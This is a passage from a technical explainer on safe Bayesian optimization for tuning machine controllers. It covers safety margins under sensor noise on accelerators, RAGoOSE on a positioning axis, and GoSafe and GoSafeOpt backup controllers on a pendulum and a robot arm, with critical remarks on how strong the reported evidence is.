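Averaging several readings of the same flight reduces sensor error but not the real variation between flights. Repeating the flight gives a better estimate of the average margin, but each repeat exposes the drone to that variation again.

Kirschner and colleagues averaged multiple evaluations on the accelerators to reduce noise in their data. Averaging helps the GP estimate the average level of a loss signal, but an interlock that reacts to short peaks can still stop the beam at a setting where the average looks safe.

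### The safety margin on the accelerators

The accelerator paper deals with this directly. Kirschner and colleagues point out that their model predicts the average level of each signal, so avoiding violations with high probability requires an extra margin when the measurements are noisy. They certify a setting only if every signal satisfies

μ(a) + βσ(a) ≤ −τ

where zero is the limit and negative values are safe. They used τ = 0.1, or 10 per cent of the limit. Unlike βσ(a), the margin τ doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

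The protection τ gives depends on the noise in each signal. Suppose the algorithm has measured a setting so often that its uncertainty is negligible, and one signal there averages 10 per cent below the limit. If the noise standard deviation is 2 per cent of the limit, the signal will almost never cross it. At 5 per cent, about one reading in 44 will cross, and at 10 per cent, about one in six. The same τ applied to every signal, so a noisy signal had less protection than a steady one.

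The risk also grows when several signals are near their limits at once. With ten signals at the margin, each with independent noise of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one crosses is 21 per cent per measurement. An engineer could give each signal a margin in proportion to its own noise, for example by requiring μ(a) + βσ(a) + 3s ≤ 0, but this permits fewer settings and may exclude the best ones.

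The full-current run that ended in an interlock used no safety margin (τ = 0), and noise in a monitor close to its limit was one of the two suspected causes. Without a margin, the algorithm could certify settings whose average reading was practically at the limit, so about half of all readings would be beyond it. For some signals, the only remaining buffer was the gap between the warning level and the level that stops the beam.

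### Noise that grows with the setting

A fixed margin is also based on the assumption that noise is equally large everywhere. On a machine, aggressive gains often amplify disturbances, so the noise grows where the average margin shrinks. Suppose the engineer measures s = 0.1 at the drone's starting gain of 1.0 and requires a margin of 0.2, or two standard deviations. If the noise at a gain of 1.3 is 0.3, the same margin is only two thirds of a standard deviation, and a gain that just meets it will give a value outside the limit on about a quarter of its flights. The GP also gives too much weight to each reading at 1.3, so its confidence bounds there are too narrow. SafeOpt's theorem still holds if the noise bound R covers the noisiest setting, but the engineer has to know how noisy that setting is before testing it.

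König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, tested an algorithm for machines with this kind of noise. RAGoOSE combines GoOSE, the relative of SafeOpt used on their earlier motion systems, with a risk-averse method that Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021) had developed for choosing settings that perform well and consistently. The algorithm runs each setting several times and calculates the mean cost f and the noise variance ρ² from the repeats. It then looks for the lowest value of

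f(a) + α·ρ²(a)

The user chooses α, which is unrelated to the α for tolerated risk in earlier sections. A larger α favours consistent settings more strongly, and with α = 0 only the average cost counts.

König and colleagues used a linear positioning axis, as in their 2024 study. RAGoOSE tuned four controller parameters, with a limit on vibration and β fixed at 3. They did one run with α = 0 and one with α = 100. Each run had 100 iterations, and each iteration tested one setting ten times, so the axis made about 2,000 test movements. They observed no violation in either run.

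Two clean runs are weak evidence of a low violation probability. The violation count also depends on how the researchers handled the ten repeats, which the paper explains for the cost but not for the vibration value. At a setting half a noise standard deviation inside the limit, the chance that at least one of ten individual readings falls outside is 97.5 per cent, while the chance that their average does is 6 per cent. If the researchers checked averages, they could have counted zero violations even if many individual movements vibrated too much.

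The "risk-averse" part of RAGoOSE concerns performance and does not make the safety rule more cautious. The algorithm models how the noise in the cost varies between settings but assumes constant noise in the safety value. König and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the variance of the constraint measurements to future work. If an axis's vibration readings became noisier at high gains, the algorithm would therefore add no extra safety margin there.

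Even the performance benefit was small on this machine:

| Method | Final cost (nm) | Noise variance (nm²) | Cost + 100 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGoOSE, α = 0 | 2.459 | 0.00919 | 3.378 |
| RAGoOSE, α = 100 | 2.543 | 0.00835 | 3.378 |
| Built-in auto-tuner | 4.987 | 0.00583 | 5.570 |

The last column is calculated from the published values. The risk-averse run found a setting with 9 per cent less variance and 3 per cent higher cost than the setting from the run that ignored variance, so the two have the same combined score. König and colleagues attribute the similarity to the axis, whose best settings also had little noise.

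The paper does report violations on an artificial function, where it compares RAGoOSE with ordinary GoOSE and with CBO, a constrained method that tolerates unsafe trials. Counted from noisy readings, the violation rates were 0.03 per cent for RAGoOSE, 0.07 per cent for GoOSE and 7.90 per cent for CBO. The paper credits RAGoOSE with fewer violations than GoOSE, but if the percentages are shares of the 6,000 iterations given in the text, the difference is two violations against four. One figure caption implies half as many iterations, and so one violation against two. Chance could easily produce either difference, and some or all of these violations may have been false alarms caused by noise.

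### When the verdict arrives

Suppose the drone exceeds its speed limit 0.8 seconds into a five-second flight. If the algorithm scores the flight only at the end, the drone may spend the remaining 4.2 seconds over the limit. If the algorithm was never given the speed limit, it may choose the same gain again. Software that checks the speed during the flight can switch to a safer controller before the drone reaches the limit.

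On the positioning axis, safety was scored only after the movement ended, because the software calculated the safety value from the frequency spectrum of the recorded velocity error. The threshold came from a few earlier experiments. As published, RAGoOSE updates its GPs only after it has evaluated a setting, which took ten movements on this axis. A setting that the GP had wrongly certified could therefore make the axis vibrate ten times before the algorithm updated its GPs, unless something else interrupted the sequence. Repeating a trial to measure noise thus increases exposure to the settings whose safety is most in doubt.

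A late reading may not even remove the setting from the certified set. In the theoretical version of SafeOpt that later work on backup controllers builds on, the lower bound for each setting can rise but never fall. This is harmless if the bounds are correct, because every certified setting is then safe, but if they are wrong, a setting stays certified even after a clear violation. The accelerator software avoided this by recalculating the certified set from the current GP after every measurement.

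An algorithm can also run without some of the relevant limits, leaving people to discover any violations from the records. Wang and colleagues ran the LineBO variants on the electric motor without the limits on steady-state error and control signal. In the low-current test on the proton accelerator, Nelder–Mead, which did not take any limits into account, exceeded one on three consecutive steps because the first violation did not affect its choice of the next setting.

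Some engineers determine which controller parameters are unsafe before tuning begins. The 2020 study *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* tested this approach on a linear axis of a grinding machine, giving the algorithm a set of unsafe parameters that experiments had already identified. The algorithm then does not have to find the safety boundary itself, but somebody still has to run those experiments, and their results apply only while the machine stays the same.

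Unlike all of these, a safety check during a trial can cut the trial short. The accelerator interlocks and the interruption at the pressure limit in the Bosch study did this, but only once the limit had been reached. A backup controller has to take over earlier, while the machine can still recover.

### GoSafe on a pendulum

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets an algorithm try settings outside the certified set. SafeOpt can only expand from its starting region, so it never reaches a better region that lies beyond a band of unsafe gains. GoSafe runs a trial with an uncertified gain and monitors the machine's state, such as its angles and speeds, so that it can switch controllers during the trial if necessary.

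The algorithm first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the machine's usual starting state. It then tries safe gains from other starting states, to learn from which states a known controller can keep the machine within its limits. Finally, it tries gains outside the certified set. As soon as the state approaches the edge of the region known to allow recovery, the software switches to a controller certified for that state.

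The hardware test used the Furuta pendulum that Tokmak and colleagues later adopted. GoSafe tuned two gains, and both the horizontal arm and the pole it balances had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. The software received the state 50 times a second, compared with the 1,000 times typical in robotics. A pole turning at 5 radians per second moves 0.1 radians between two such readings, so the switch has to happen well before the limit. It happened when the lower bound on the remaining distance to the limit fell below 1. If that distance was in radians, its largest possible value was about 1.57, so the trigger was very cautious.

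Most of the trials with uncertified gains ended in a switch to the backup. Eventually one succeeded, and GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than any in the first. Baumann and colleagues report that the pole never dropped in "multiple runs" of the algorithm. That statement doesn't cover the limit on the arm, and they don't give the total number of runs or switches.

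Interrupted trials do not count as violations, which is reasonable because the backup kept the machine within its limits. But the result is therefore a test of the whole system, including the backup. It is weak evidence of how well the GP predicts safety for new gains, many of which the researchers expected to be unsafe.

An interrupted trial also doesn't show what the safety value would have been without the switch. GoSafe records the value as zero, which is exactly at the limit. Zero is too pessimistic if the gain would have recovered by itself and too optimistic if the pole would have fallen. In the second case, the GP may underestimate how quickly safety deteriorates nearby.

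For comparison, the researchers ran EIC, a method that discourages unsafe settings but doesn't forbid them. It reached a similar controller after only 28 iterations and 10 failures in one run, and 18 iterations and 7 failures in another. These failures show that the pendulum was easy to upset, but not how many failures the backup prevented. EIC's lengthscale for the gains was also ten times as long as GoSafe's, which encourages larger steps.

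### GoSafeOpt on a robot arm

Exploring starting states takes many trials, and the number grows quickly with the number of state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed that stage. Whenever a certified controller completes a trial, the algorithm stores the controller along with every state the machine passed through. Because the controller was safe from each of those states onwards, it should be safe from there again and can serve as a backup.

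During a trial with an uncertified setting, the software looks for a stored state x_s with a controller whose lower bound on safety, l, satisfies

l ≥ L·(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

Here x is the current state, L is an upper bound on how fast safety can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the machine can move before the next check. If no stored state satisfies the condition, the software switches to the backup with the largest guaranteed margin.

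Suppose a robot arm must stay clear of a wall, and a stored controller has a lower bound of 10 centimetres on the arm's distance from the forbidden zone. For simplicity, let L be 1, describe the state by position alone, and let the arm move at most 3 centimetres between checks. When the arm is 4 centimetres from the stored state, the right-hand side is 4 + 3 = 7, which is below 10, so the trial continues. Two checks later the arm is 8 centimetres away and the right-hand side is 11, so the software switches to the backup, which still has a guaranteed margin of 2 centimetres. Without the allowance Ξ, the software might not have switched until the arm was more than 10 centimetres away, when the guarantee no longer held.

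In the hardware test, a seven-joint Franka arm followed a path near a wall while GoSafeOpt tuned three gains. A violation meant coming too close to the wall, and the limit included a buffer, so the arm could cross it without a collision. The software received the state 250 times a second and checked 100 times a second whether to switch to a backup controller. GoSafeOpt had no violations in three runs of 50 iterations. SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt that stays within the certified set, also had none but found a worse controller. Three runs without a violation are consistent with a violation probability of up to 63 per cent per run. Sukhija and colleagues show one occasion when the backup turned the arm away from the wall but don't give the number of switches.

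One of their simulations, in which an arm had to reach a target position, did contain violations. About 99.9 per cent of the trials were safe, so roughly four of the 4,000 trials across 20 runs were unsafe. All of the violations occurred while the algorithm was trying certified settings. GoSafeOpt uses its backup only for uncertified settings, because certified ones are supposed to need no supervision. The certificates failed even though β was unusually large, at 4 compared with 3 on the real arm. The researchers suggest raising β to avoid such failures, although this would slow learning.

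An engineer could leave the monitor running in every trial, but unlike a conventional interlock, it would not be an independent safeguard, because the lower bound l comes from the same GP that certifies settings. If the true margin in the wall example were 4 centimetres instead of 10, the software would still not trigger the backup until the arm was 8 centimetres from the stored state, and the backup might then be unable to keep the arm out of the forbidden zone.

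### What the backup assumes

GoSafeOpt's theorem also covers the trials with uncertified settings, with the same failure probability δ as SafeOpt's. It requires the RKHS norm and Lipschitz constants from SafeOpt's theory, plus a known limit Ξ on movement between checks. On the arm, Sukhija and colleagues replaced the condition above with one that uses fixed distance thresholds and takes less computation. They used a simulator to find suitable ranges for the thresholds and GP settings, then refined most of these values in cautious experiments on the arm. They acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

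The safety limit must also apply to each moment separately, as a minimum distance from a wall does. The motor's control-signal limit doesn't qualify because it capped a total, a sum of squares, at 100,000. If an uncertified setting had added 60,000 before the switch and the backup another 60,000 afterwards, the trial would have broken the limit even though neither part did so alone. The vibration limit on the positioning axis doesn't qualify either, because a frequency spectrum describes a stretch of movement rather than a single state.

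Sensor noise leaves less time to switch. The main proof assumes exact state measurements, and an appendix adds an allowance d for error in the current and stored readings. With d = 2 centimetres in the wall example, the software would have to switch when the arm appeared more than 5 centimetres from the stored state, instead of 7. The appendix bounds the chance of an excessive error at one check, but a ten-second trial with 100 checks a second includes 1,000 checks. To keep the sum of their separate risks within 1 per cent, the chance of an excessive error at each check would have to be no more than 1 in 100,000.

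The measured state must contain everything that affects what happens next. For the Franka arm, this state was the hand's position and velocity. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand in the same place with different joint angles, so it may move differently from two states that look identical in the measurements. Motor temperature or a loose payload could also affect its motion without being measured.

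Real variation between trials is the hardest problem for this approach. The theory assumes a deterministic machine, meaning that the same controller started from the same state always produces the same movement. With gusts or slipping parts, a backup that worked once from a given state may fail the next time. An uncertified setting also joins the certified set permanently once it completes a trial without a switch to a backup. If disturbances would force a switch in one trial out of ten at that setting, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing its first trial, and the algorithm will then run it again without supervision.
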